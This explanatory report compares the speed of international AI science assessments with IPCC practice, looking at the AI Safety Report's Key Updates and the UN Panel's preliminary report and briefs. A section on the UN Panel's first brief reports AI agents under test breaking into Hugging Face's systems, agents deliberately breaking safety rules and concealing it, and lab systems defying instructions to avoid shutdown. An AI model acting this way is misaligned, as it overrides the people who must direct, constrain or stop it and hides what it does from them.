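# Rapid assessment cycles and interim briefs for international AI science bodies

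## Why do scientific assessments usually take years, and why is that a problem for AI?

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts synthesise existing research for policymakers. Governments use these reports on climate change, biodiversity and the ozone layer, where negotiators need a shared account of the facts before they can bargain over what to do. Two international projects now produce them on artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which has the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Each project aims to publish a full report every year, with shorter publications in between.

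Older bodies have much longer assessment cycles, with several years between the start of work on one full assessment and the start of the next. The usual point of comparison is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN-backed body whose members are governments. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) puts its process at five to seven years. The most recent cycle, the sixth, took even longer, from 2015 to 2023. The IPCC chose over 700 authors for it, many other researchers contributed to the writing, and thousands of experts reviewed the drafts, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025).

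### The IPCC's procedure, step by step

Work on a report begins with scoping. Under the IPCC's rules of procedure (IPCC, 2013), experts meet to draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. For the sixth assessment's volume on physical science, the first of three, the IPCC held the scoping meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2017, and governments approved the outline that September. Governments that helped set the questions can less easily dismiss the answers as irrelevant, but they also get an early chance to exclude topics. The Cambridge University Press chapter *Governmental Approval* reports that some governments have opposed references to "fossil fuel", in part because oil producers preferred not to draw attention to the main causes of warming.

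Next, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses from the nominees and other experts known for their publications. Under the IPCC rules, the bureau has to aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, gender balance, and at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries. This process takes time, but it protects the report against the charge that a small circle from a few rich countries wrote it.

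The authors then write a first draft, which outside experts review, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts review the second draft together for at least eight more. Governments also comment in writing, in a further round, on the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials will actually read. Two to four review editors per chapter oversee the handling of comments, and the IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check how an objection was handled. Authors who cannot agree record the disagreement in standardised terms for uncertainty rather than voting, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes.

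Scientific assessments take a lot of work. GERICS (2023), a German climate service centre, counts 42,001 review comments on the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, or about 460 for each of its 91 authors. The workload is also growing. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) found that the climate literature grew by more than 500% between the fourth and sixth assessments, and the number of review comments by more than 260%.

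The last step is line-by-line approval, in which government delegates agree on every sentence of the summary. The full report needs only "acceptance", which means that governments endorse it as a balanced view of the subject without debating the wording. IPCC rules set aside five to seven working days of a plenary session for the synthesis report that closes a cycle. Authors attend, and GERICS's *IPCC AR6 made easy* explains that they decide whether the changes governments propose are scientifically correct.

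Governments thereby endorse the findings. Buck and colleagues note that delegations in the UN climate negotiations usually do not question the approved summary afterwards. Buck and colleagues also value the discussions that lead to the summary as much as the text itself. But Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that political compromise has led the IPCC to make overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts.

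A body that dropped line-by-line government approval and changed nothing else would still need years to complete an assessment. The IPCC's physical science volume took 51 months from its scoping meeting to its approval in August 2021, although three review rounds of eight weeks add up to only about five and a half months. Nineteen months passed between the approval of the outline and the start of the first expert review, while the bureau chose authors and the authors read and wrote. Another eight months separated the first review from the second, and 14 more followed the close of the second, which the IPCC had extended by almost six weeks.

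### Shorter cycles and reports in between

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, has a shorter assessment cycle. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* gives it as three years, compared with six to seven for the IPCC. Governments still take part in scoping and approve the summaries, though Pouget and colleagues describe that approval as typically less detailed than the IPCC's. IPBES also forms working groups when it needs them and dissolves them afterwards, while the IPCC keeps three permanent ones. A body can therefore keep governments involved and finish in about half the time, although three years is still a long time in AI.

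Older bodies have also long published reports between their full assessments. The IPCC does this mainly through special reports, which each assess one issue. According to Carbon Brief, a climate news site, it published three during its eight-year sixth cycle: one in 2018 on 1.5°C of warming, and two in 2019, one on land and one on the oceans and frozen regions.

Special reports are narrower than full assessments, but they are still slow because they follow the same rules on scoping, review and approval. According to the chapter *A New Assessment Cycle*, governments invited the IPCC to write the 1.5°C report in 2015, alongside the Paris Agreement, and it appeared in October 2018. For an earlier report on extreme weather and disasters, the archived web page *IPCC Process* records that more than 100 experts met in Oslo in March 2009 to advise on whether to write it. Carbon Brief's *How the diversity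 of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* lists the finished report under 2012. In the current cycle, the IPCC (2025) has planned just one special report, on cities. Its first expert review opened in October 2025 and it is due in March 2027, so review and publication alone take 17 months.

The IPCC does have a faster format, the technical paper, which goes through two reviews of at least four weeks each and does not need plenary approval. But under IPCC rules, the information in a technical paper must come from existing assessment and special reports, so the format cannot be used to update the evidence, only to explain old findings to a new audience.

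Climate scientists filled that gap from outside the IPCC. Since 2023, Piers Forster and colleagues have published a yearly paper, "Indicators of Global Climate Change", in *Earth System Science Data*. It recalculates a small set of the IPCC's headline numbers, such as human-caused warming and the remaining carbon budget, with methods that follow the sixth assessment. It goes through journal peer review but not government approval.

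The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, requires its parties to review the science at least every four years. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel also reports every year on matters such as progress with substitutes and countries' requests for exemptions. In both cases, the yearly report covers a narrow set of questions using an established method, which is probably why it can be finished on schedule. But AI has few indicators as settled as global temperature.

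### How old a report's evidence becomes

According to Pouget and colleagues, AI strains this system because areas of scientific agreement shift as the technology advances. Companies also hold much of the most current data and do not publish it, and researchers often release important work outside peer review because review would delay it. There is also a large volume of research to assess. Bommasani reports that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025.

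Suppose a report appears every T months, and its evidence cutoff, the date after which its authors consider no new research, falls L months before publication. Its newest evidence is L months old on the day it comes out and L + T months old just before the next report replaces it. Someone who consults the latest report at a random moment will find its newest evidence L + T/2 months old on average.

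Whether a years-long assessment is a problem depends on how fast its subject changes. The best-known measure of change in AI is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself works. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

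Dividing months by 3.6 gives the number of doublings. The table assumes a cutoff three months before publication.

| Time between reports (T) | Doublings in that time | Greatest age of the newest evidence (L + T) | Doublings by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 9 months | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 15 months | 4.2 |
| 3 years | 10 | 39 months | 10.8 |
| 7 years | 23 | 87 months | 24 |

At 3.3 doublings a year, the time horizon of AI models grows roughly tenfold annually. With the three-month lag added, a yearly report will, in the weeks before the next edition replaces it, describe models whose time horizon is about one-eighteenth that of the latest models. For a half-yearly report, the factor is between five and six. The seven-year row is a calculation, not a forecast, since 23 doublings would multiply the horizon by more than eight million and nobody knows whether the trend will last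 that long. It does show that a report on an IPCC-length cycle could not usefully describe AI capabilities.

In the formula, the lag L counts in full towards the average age of the evidence, while the interval T counts only by half, so taking one month off the time between cutoff and publication helps a reader as much as bringing the reports two months closer together. An AI assessment that fixed its evidence and then went through three eight-week reviews would be about 1.5 doublings behind on the day it was published. Shorter reviews, however, lead to more errors and less trust. The true lag is also somewhat longer than L, because the underlying research takes time. METR says that one evaluation typically needs at least one to two weeks, and that it does not evaluate some model releases.

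The 3.6-month figure held up when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That does not affect the calculation above, which uses only the doubling time. However, the same analysis could not rule out a bias from METR having hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

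Some doublings may also be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Outside that flat stretch, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, and the leading models had passed the flat stretch by 2025. Even so, the number of doublings is best used to measure how outdated a published figure is, and is a poor guide to how much more capable AI has become in general.

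### Subjects that move more slowly

The measure also covers a limited range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons doubled every two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and software, so the software trend was not unusual among intellectual tasks. But the horizons themselves vary widely in length. METR (2026) puts those for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on a screen, at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

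Model tests are even less direct evidence of AI's effects on employment and education. METR gives several reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The human completion times come from people new to the task, and an experienced employee who knows the project would get more done in eight hours. The effect of AI on jobs or schooling also depends on how quickly employers and schools adopt it and change how they work, which model tests do not measure.

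The evidence on these subjects also arrives slowly. A study of what pupils learn over a school year takes at least a year. If, hypothetically, the findings on AI in schools changed substantially every three years, the newest evidence in a yearly report published three months after its evidence cutoff would never be more than 15 months old, less than half that period. A six-monthly edition would mostly repeat the one before. One schedule may therefore not suit every subject an AI assessment covers.

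However, a subject may change quickly even when evidence about it arrives slowly. Jobs, for example, could change well before the statistics show it. More frequent reports would do little about that lag, because an assessment body can only summarise what others have already measured.

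## What faster schedules were proposed for AI, and what did the UN adopt?

In mid-2024, UN member states were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Recent drafts included a scientific panel on AI that would report every year. Over the following year, researchers and advisers proposed several designs, nearly all with a yearly report. The designs differed on whether the UN should write the report, how much control governments should have over the text, and what should appear between editions.

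### Two reports at different speeds

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues described an ideal assessment that would appear at least once a year, cover every important issue, meet high scientific standards, draw on current data from around the world and be accepted by governments as a basis for action. They argued that no single organisation could achieve all of these aims because they conflict.

Authors can finish a report on the risks of advanced AI fairly quickly, but its narrow scope would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the economic benefits. Pouget and colleagues thought much of the world, including China and France, might fall into this group. A report that also covers benefits and other kinds of AI takes longer and leaves more to disagree about. Countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States might object that it dilutes the discussion of risk.

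Rigour and timeliness also conflict because much of the newest evidence is unpublished company data. To use it in a yearly report, authors have to negotiate access and check the material every year, and the firms supplying it have a commercial interest in what they disclose.

Government involvement helps to win acceptance, as it does for the IPCC. But it also slows the work and lets political interests influence the text, especially where the evidence is uncertain, such as in estimates of how likely a future scenario is.

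The Safety Report's first months fit this account. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023, and an interim version was ready by May 2024. But the UK set the procedures alone, only a few dozen mostly rich countries took part, and the report left out systems such as facial recognition. Even with this narrow scope, Ireland's representative on the advisory panel objected that the tone was too negative. Still, one report is not enough to show that the aims must always conflict, and most of the paper's other evidence comes from bodies on climate, biodiversity and radiation.

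Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce one over several years, covering a broad range of risks and benefits, with governments as closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues valued the negotiation itself because participants would also work on AI policy at home and in other international forums. A separate body would publish the other report, on the risks of advanced AI, at least once a year. Independent academics would have editorial control, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The report could then include forecasts and scenarios, which governments might otherwise turn into political disputes.

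They advised against giving the UN both jobs because it would have many subjects to cover and its staff would know less about advanced AI than the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that supported the Safety Report. To host the yearly report, they considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD (a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries) and the International Science Council (a non-governmental organisation), but found none ideal. If only one process was possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable.

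The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own, and the two bodies could share experts. But Pouget and colleagues did not want either report to depend on the other. If the yearly report had to wait for a UN process to reach some result, a dispute among governments would delay it. Its authors might also feel pressure to align their findings with the UN's. A UN report that relied on a single outside source could make some governments feel excluded, and they might reject it. Pouget and colleagues added that a good report can have influence without formal links, citing the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the UK government, which the UN later used in its own work.

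### A UN panel that updates its evidence every six months

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended a single independent panel that would report annually on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. Between annual reports, the panel would publish quarterly digests of research on how AI could help achieve the UN's development goals, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks.

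In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) described in much more detail how a UN panel could publish quickly. The proposal came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and responded to the "zero draft", the first negotiating text for the UN Panel. Trager had also contributed to the two-track paper eight months earlier.

Four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each would do most of the work. One would cover the capabilities and risks of AI, another its effects on the economy and society, another access to AI and the skills to use it, and the last its uses for sustainable development. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would oversee and chair the groups and write the annual report. Committee members could have no current ties to governments or industry, but each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, because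 companies have the most recent information.

Each group would publish a report and, six months later, an update. The committee could start drafting the annual report from the first set of reports and revise it when the updates arrived. It would publish the annual report in time for the Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance. If the Dialogue were in July, for example, the groups might report in October and update in April, which would leave the committee three months to finish.

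That makes nine scheduled publications a year, two from each group plus the annual report. The groups would also write ad hoc reports on urgent subjects, in less than the usual six months. The expert committee or a council of governments could request one, but the chair of the working group would decide.

The working groups would release a preliminary draft of each report as soon as they approved it, and a final version after consultation with the expert committee. Readers would get the evidence sooner, but the text might still change. The annual report would gain less, because it would summarise documents that were already some months old and then go to governments for approval. The working groups' reports would therefore be a better source of current information.

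Governments would take part through a council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. The council would approve the choice of experts and the annual report. Any member could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. A single government could therefore not hold up the report, as it can under the IPCC's line-by-line approval. But final approval would also need a two-thirds majority if the council could not reach consensus, so 14 states together could block the report.

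Reports would include all credible positions on an issue, so the experts would not have to settle their disagreements before publishing.

The paper is inconsistent about how a working group's report is approved. The section on the expert committee lists a two-thirds majority, while the section on the working groups lists consensus. Morse and colleagues may have meant that a group agrees on its draft by consensus and the committee then votes on it, but elsewhere they mention only consultation with the committee. Under a consensus rule, one member could delay a report due in six months.

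The schedule would also mean a heavy workload for experts who have other full-time jobs. Morse and colleagues expected some of them to leave after a short time, so they wanted each group to have an institution as vice-chair to retain the experience gained from earlier reports. For the group on capabilities and risks, they suggested the UK institute behind the Safety Report, partly because this would make the two reports easier to integrate. Pouget and colleagues had warned that too close a connection could slow the independent report.

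### Other proposals on frequency

Some proposals set different schedules for different subjects. The AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden did so in its response to a UN consultation (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025, *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*). It proposed an annual report, quarterly reports on good practice, in-depth assessments of subjects such as bias and misinformation every one to two years, and forecasts of AI's opportunities every two to three years. It also proposed rapid briefings on urgent developments, such as a technical breakthrough, whenever necessary.

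The slower schedules make sense for subjects such as education, where evidence builds up gradually. But the items with a fixed schedule already add up to about six publications a year for a panel of 35 to 50 experts with a small secretariat. Dignum and colleagues also wanted the same panel to examine and resolve disputes over issues such as algorithmic discrimination, which would leave its members less time to write.

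*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal from researchers at the Oxford Martin School for national AI safety institutes to publish joint reports annually or biannually. Some of these institutes test advanced models themselves, so they would have recent evidence. However, Pouget and colleagues rated the network of institutes weak on global inclusion, because only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting one up.

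Bommasani focused more on agreement among scientists than on the frequency of reports. The Safety Report collects evidence, but Bommasani found no established process for AI researchers to reach consensus on questions that matter for policy, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy. Bommasani proposed that the NeurIPS conference create a standing working group that would deliberate throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference each December. Surveys before and after the conference would measure how far researchers agreed.

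This plan sets no timetable for reports, but it could help keep them fast. The Safety Report already takes a team of more than a hundred people many months. Bommasani would therefore leave NeurIPS to seek consensus and have the report pass on the results. Bommasani also warned that parallel attempts at consensus can fragment it. Two international reports could also fragment consensus if they reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

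### From the zero draft to resolution 79/325

Governments had asked for flexibility from the start. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised their views in February, proposed that the panel publish assessments "at least once per year" and specialised briefs when it saw a need. Reports would come out before the Global Dialogue, in all six official UN languages.

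Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, issued the zero draft on 19 March, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a civil-society news page. The draft proposed a panel with two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint a 20-member expert committee to oversee all publications and set up working groups to write assessments and technical briefs. The General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to those documents. The advisory members would serve in a personal capacity, so even this draft gave governments no vote on their text. The draft called for "timely and responsive outputs", including one annual report.

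The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, welcomed the expert committee as small and agile enough to keep up with innovation (ICC, 2025). It also asked for a clear statement that the panel would not conduct new research. The final resolution limits the panel to "existing research" but drops the small committee.

By 15 May, the negotiators had replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40 members. They had also added a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, which would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The UN (2025) draft of 4 June dropped the plenary and required the panel to give the General Assembly only one update a year. The UN (2025) draft of 24 June raised this to up to two updates a year.

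The negotiators also became less ambitious about speed. They replaced February's "at least once per year" with one annual report, and in June they dropped the words "timely and responsive".

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, the UN Panel writes one annual report, which is to inform policy without prescribing it, and presents it at the Global Dialogue. The clause on shorter publications is ambiguous. The phrase "summary report including thematic briefs as it deems necessary" could mean that the briefs are parts of the annual report, but the UN's *FAQ* describes them as something the Panel may prepare in addition.

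The Panel also updates the General Assembly on its work up to twice a year. The co-chairs appear before the Assembly and hear governments' views, but they do not have to present new evidence about AI, so these updates are quite different from the six-monthly ones that Morse and colleagues proposed.

No government votes on what the Panel writes, and the UN states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments can influence the Panel in other ways. The General Assembly appoints the members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends, and in 2027 it may decide whether the Panel continues on its present terms. The secretariat must work within existing UN resources, so the Panel also depends on voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations.

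The resolution omits the February paper's requirements on translation and on publication before the Dialogue. The Panel can therefore keep working until shortly before the meeting, but governments may then have little time to read the report.

### Which ideas the UN took up

| Design | Full report | Between full reports | Governments' control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track proposal: UN report | Every several years | Not specified | Extensive, on the IPCC model |
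| Two-track proposal: independent report | At least yearly | Not specified | Very limited |
| High-level Advisory Body | Yearly | Quarterly digests, ad hoc reports | Not specified |
| AI Policy Lab | Yearly | Quarterly practice reports, rapid briefings and others | Not specified |
| Oxford Martin design | Yearly | Two publications a year from each working group, ad hoc reports | Council of 40 states can amend by two-thirds |
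| Zero draft | Yearly | Technical briefs | None |
| Resolution 79/325 | Yearly | Optional thematic briefs | None |

The resolution comes closest to the High-level Advisory Body's plan but leaves out the quarterly digests. It has the same annual report, on the same timing, as the design by Morse and colleagues, but it has no council of states and does not require the evidence to be updated every six months. Assuming a cutoff three months before publication, the newest published evidence would have been at most nine months old with those updates, compared with 15 months without them.

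The Panel could still set up much of the proposed system itself, because the resolution lets it form working groups as needed and choose when to publish briefs. The Panel's first publication, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, came out in July 2026, with thematic briefs to follow.

The UN rejected the slow, intergovernmental report that Pouget and colleagues wanted from it. The UN Panel covers the broad range of subjects they proposed for the UN, but it has the yearly schedule and independent authors they proposed for a separate body. They had considered a similar model, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. They thought it would work less well for AI because radiation science is relatively stable, the committee does not address the technology's economic benefits, and only 31 countries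 sit on it.

They feared that a UN process led by scientists would dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to win governments' support. The consensus vote does not show whether they were right, because governments agreed to a procedure before seeing any findings.

There are two separate reports, since the Safety Report has continued outside the UN. But scientists lead both, and both are meant to appear yearly, so the slow half of the two-track plan has no counterpart. The resolution does not make either report wait for the other. The main link between them is Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and was elected co-chair of the UN Panel in March 2026, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. Pouget and colleagues had suggested sharing experts as one way to coordinate the two reports without making either depend on the other.

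## How have the interim updates and thematic briefs worked so far?

The Safety Report has the longer record. Its interim version came out in May 2024 and its first full edition in January 2025. Two Key Updates, which are short reports on selected developments between full editions, came out before the second edition in February 2026. The UN Panel first met in March 2026 and has since published one report and two thematic briefs. Both efforts work far faster than the IPCC, but neither has yet settled on a regular schedule for publishing between its main reports.

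### The Safety Report's two Key Updates

The first Key Update, on AI capabilities and their implications for risk, came out on 15 October 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl presented it in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explaining that the field moves too quickly for one report a year to capture. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were also the lead writers of the next full report, the second edition.

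The October update's main example was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. In January 2025 these models were new and their importance was unclear. By October, developers were training all major general-purpose models this way. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% at the start of the year to about 25%. The 50% time horizon of the best systems had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. The August figure was about two months old when the update appeared, which is a shorter lag than the three months assumed in the first section's table.

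Bengio and colleagues also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released new models with added protections because of the information the models could give about dangerous weapons. The companies had not shown that the models were dangerous, but they could not rule it out. This finding was probably more useful than another test score to a government deciding whether to regulate.

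Findings on slower-moving subjects had hardly changed. AI's overall effect on the labour market was still limited, the evidence on productivity was mixed, and AI systems succeeded less than 40% of the time in realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service.

The second Key Update followed on 25 November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management. It kept the full report's advisory structure. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) lists an Expert Advisory Panel with representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, who gave "technical feedback only". These representatives can be working scientists; Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025). The department also lists Australian contributors from civil society and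 industry, such as the Gradient Institute.

The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that over 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. The announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), says the report covers capabilities, emerging risks, and the state of risk management and safeguards. The two Key Updates had already split these topics between them, so they worked partly as early instalments of the second edition, which must have reduced the extra work.

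The timing was less helpful to readers. More than eight months passed between the first edition and the first update, and then three publications came out in 16 weeks. The update on safeguards was only ten weeks old when the second edition covered the subject again. Spacing the two updates evenly over the year would have kept every gap between publications to about four months or less.

No further Key Update appears to have followed in 2026. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), a page last changed in June 2026, still describes the November report as the second of two. By early December, ten months had passed since the second edition. METR's researchers measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for AI time horizons, and at that rate they grow about sevenfold in ten months. The argument given for updating the 2025 report applies at least as strongly to the 2026 one.

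### The UN Panel's report in 120 days

The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members to three-year terms on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries. The Panel first met on 3 March, according to Oweke's article. It published its report 120 days later, on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

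The co-chairs described how the Panel had worked when they briefed the General Assembly on 19 June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members formed seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and ranked the groups they wanted to join. Members could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer kept each group on schedule, and the whole Panel met weekly. In April the members met in person in Madrid, where they created a small editorial group to make urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

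Morse and colleagues had wanted each working group to publish its own reports. The Panel's groups instead contributed to a single document, which saved time but left readers with nothing to read until July.

The resolution had called for an annual report, but the Panel titled this one "preliminary". Bengio told the Assembly that the members chose to deliver a preliminary assessment because the time between their appointment in February and the Dialogue in July was too short for a comprehensive report. He said that the first annual report would follow in 2027. The Panel's web page, *Preliminary Report*, instead refers to the "next annual report", which will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. It is therefore unclear whether the report that the Panel had ready for the July Dialogue counts as the annual report for 2026.

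Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* gives the length of the Panel's report as 59 pages. About nine of these are references. Several works, including the 2026 Safety Report, are listed twice, which suggests that the Panel assembled the list in a hurry. The Panel's page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

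The Panel alone decided what went into the report. According to the UN report's disclaimer, the text represents a broad consensus, and members need not endorse every point. Bengio mentioned consultations with outside experts only as something the Panel might set up later, so the July report probably had no external review round like the IPCC's.

The need for 40 people to agree also affected the content. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that consensus pushes a text towards the centre, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government therefore cannot assume from a mild statement in the report, or from the lack of any statement, that no member is more worried.

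In the report's closing chapter, on gaps and next steps, the Panel lists subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI makes whole economies more productive, how it affects jobs, and whether governance instruments work in practice. It also names possible subjects for thematic briefs: the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the use of AI in areas such as courts and financial markets. Some of these match the gaps, but the Panel does no research of its own, so a brief can only describe such a gap, not fill it.

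### A brief prompted by an incident

The Panel's first brief covered none of the subjects the Panel had named. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported an attack from an unknown source, according to Masaracchia, writing for the website DataEthics. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

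The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure, as heads of state gathered in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for a text its editors have not finished. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), mentions no outside peer review.

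In the brief, the Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

In its July report, the Panel relied on laboratory studies for its statement that AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Less than three months later, it could assess a case outside the laboratory. Without the brief, governments would have waited until May 2027 for the Panel's view, around ten months after the incident.

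The Panel gave two explanations of what had gone wrong. The more obvious is that people neglected basic cybersecurity while AI capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards. The more worrying is that current training methods may give agents their own goals, so that they deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do. Better security would largely fix the first problem. If the second explanation is right, safeguards that work today may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

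One incident is not enough to determine how much weight each explanation deserves, so the Panel compared it with wider research on AI agents and separated what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable systems. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as reassuring. It had to reach these judgements while OpenAI and Hugging Face were still investigating and, as Masaracchia describes, releasing information gradually.

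### A brief timed for a summit

The second brief covers AI capacity-building, or how countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use AI. Its publication date is slightly uncertain. A UN library entry, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is dated 20 November 2026, while Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that the Panel's findings were announced on Sunday 22 November. Both dates fall just before the Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November.

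The Panel's main finding is that a country can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. It can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build its own for particular tasks. The Panel also found that data and its governance are the most reusable investment but currently attract the least money. Users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, so a model that is safe in English may not be safe in another language. According to UNIN's summary, countries can check this with tests developed with native speakers.

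Much of this develops points from July's preliminary report, which already argued that access to AI brings little benefit without investment in data, skills, workflows and institutions, and covered weak performance in many languages. Unlike the first brief, which assessed something that had just happened, the second gave governments more detail and practical examples on a subject that changes slowly.

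A body can plan a report on a known subject months ahead, as the Safety Report apparently did with its two Key Updates. To report on an incident, which it cannot plan for, a body needs members with time to spare and a quick way to agree on a text. The UN Panel has produced both kinds of report, but two briefs are too few to show whether it can keep doing so while writing its annual report.

Responding to events can also displace planned work. No brief on the environment, child safety or governance instruments had appeared by the end of November. Neither of the two published briefs was about the general trend in AI capabilities, although the Panel had promised to update its report throughout the year. In July it cited a study that estimated the doubling time of AI time horizons at four to seven months. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is already below that range.

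### The intervals compared

| Body | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | 8 months |
| Safety Report | First edition | First Key Update, 15 October 2025 | Over 8 months |
| Safety Report | First Key Update | Second Key Update, 25 November 2025 | 41 days |
| Safety Report | Second Key Update | Second edition, 3 February 2026 | 70 days |
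| UN Panel | First meeting, 3 March 2026 | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 | 120 days |
| UN Panel | Preliminary report | First brief, 21 September 2026 | 82 days |
| UN Panel | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | First brief | 62 days |
| UN Panel | First brief | Second brief, 20–22 November 2026 | 60–62 days |
| UN Panel | Preliminary report | Next annual report, due May 2027 | About 10 months |

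These intervals run between publications, so most do not measure how long a text took to write. Work on the second Key Update probably started before the first one came out. The 62 days for the first brief come closest to a production time, because nobody could have begun assessing the incident before it became public in July.

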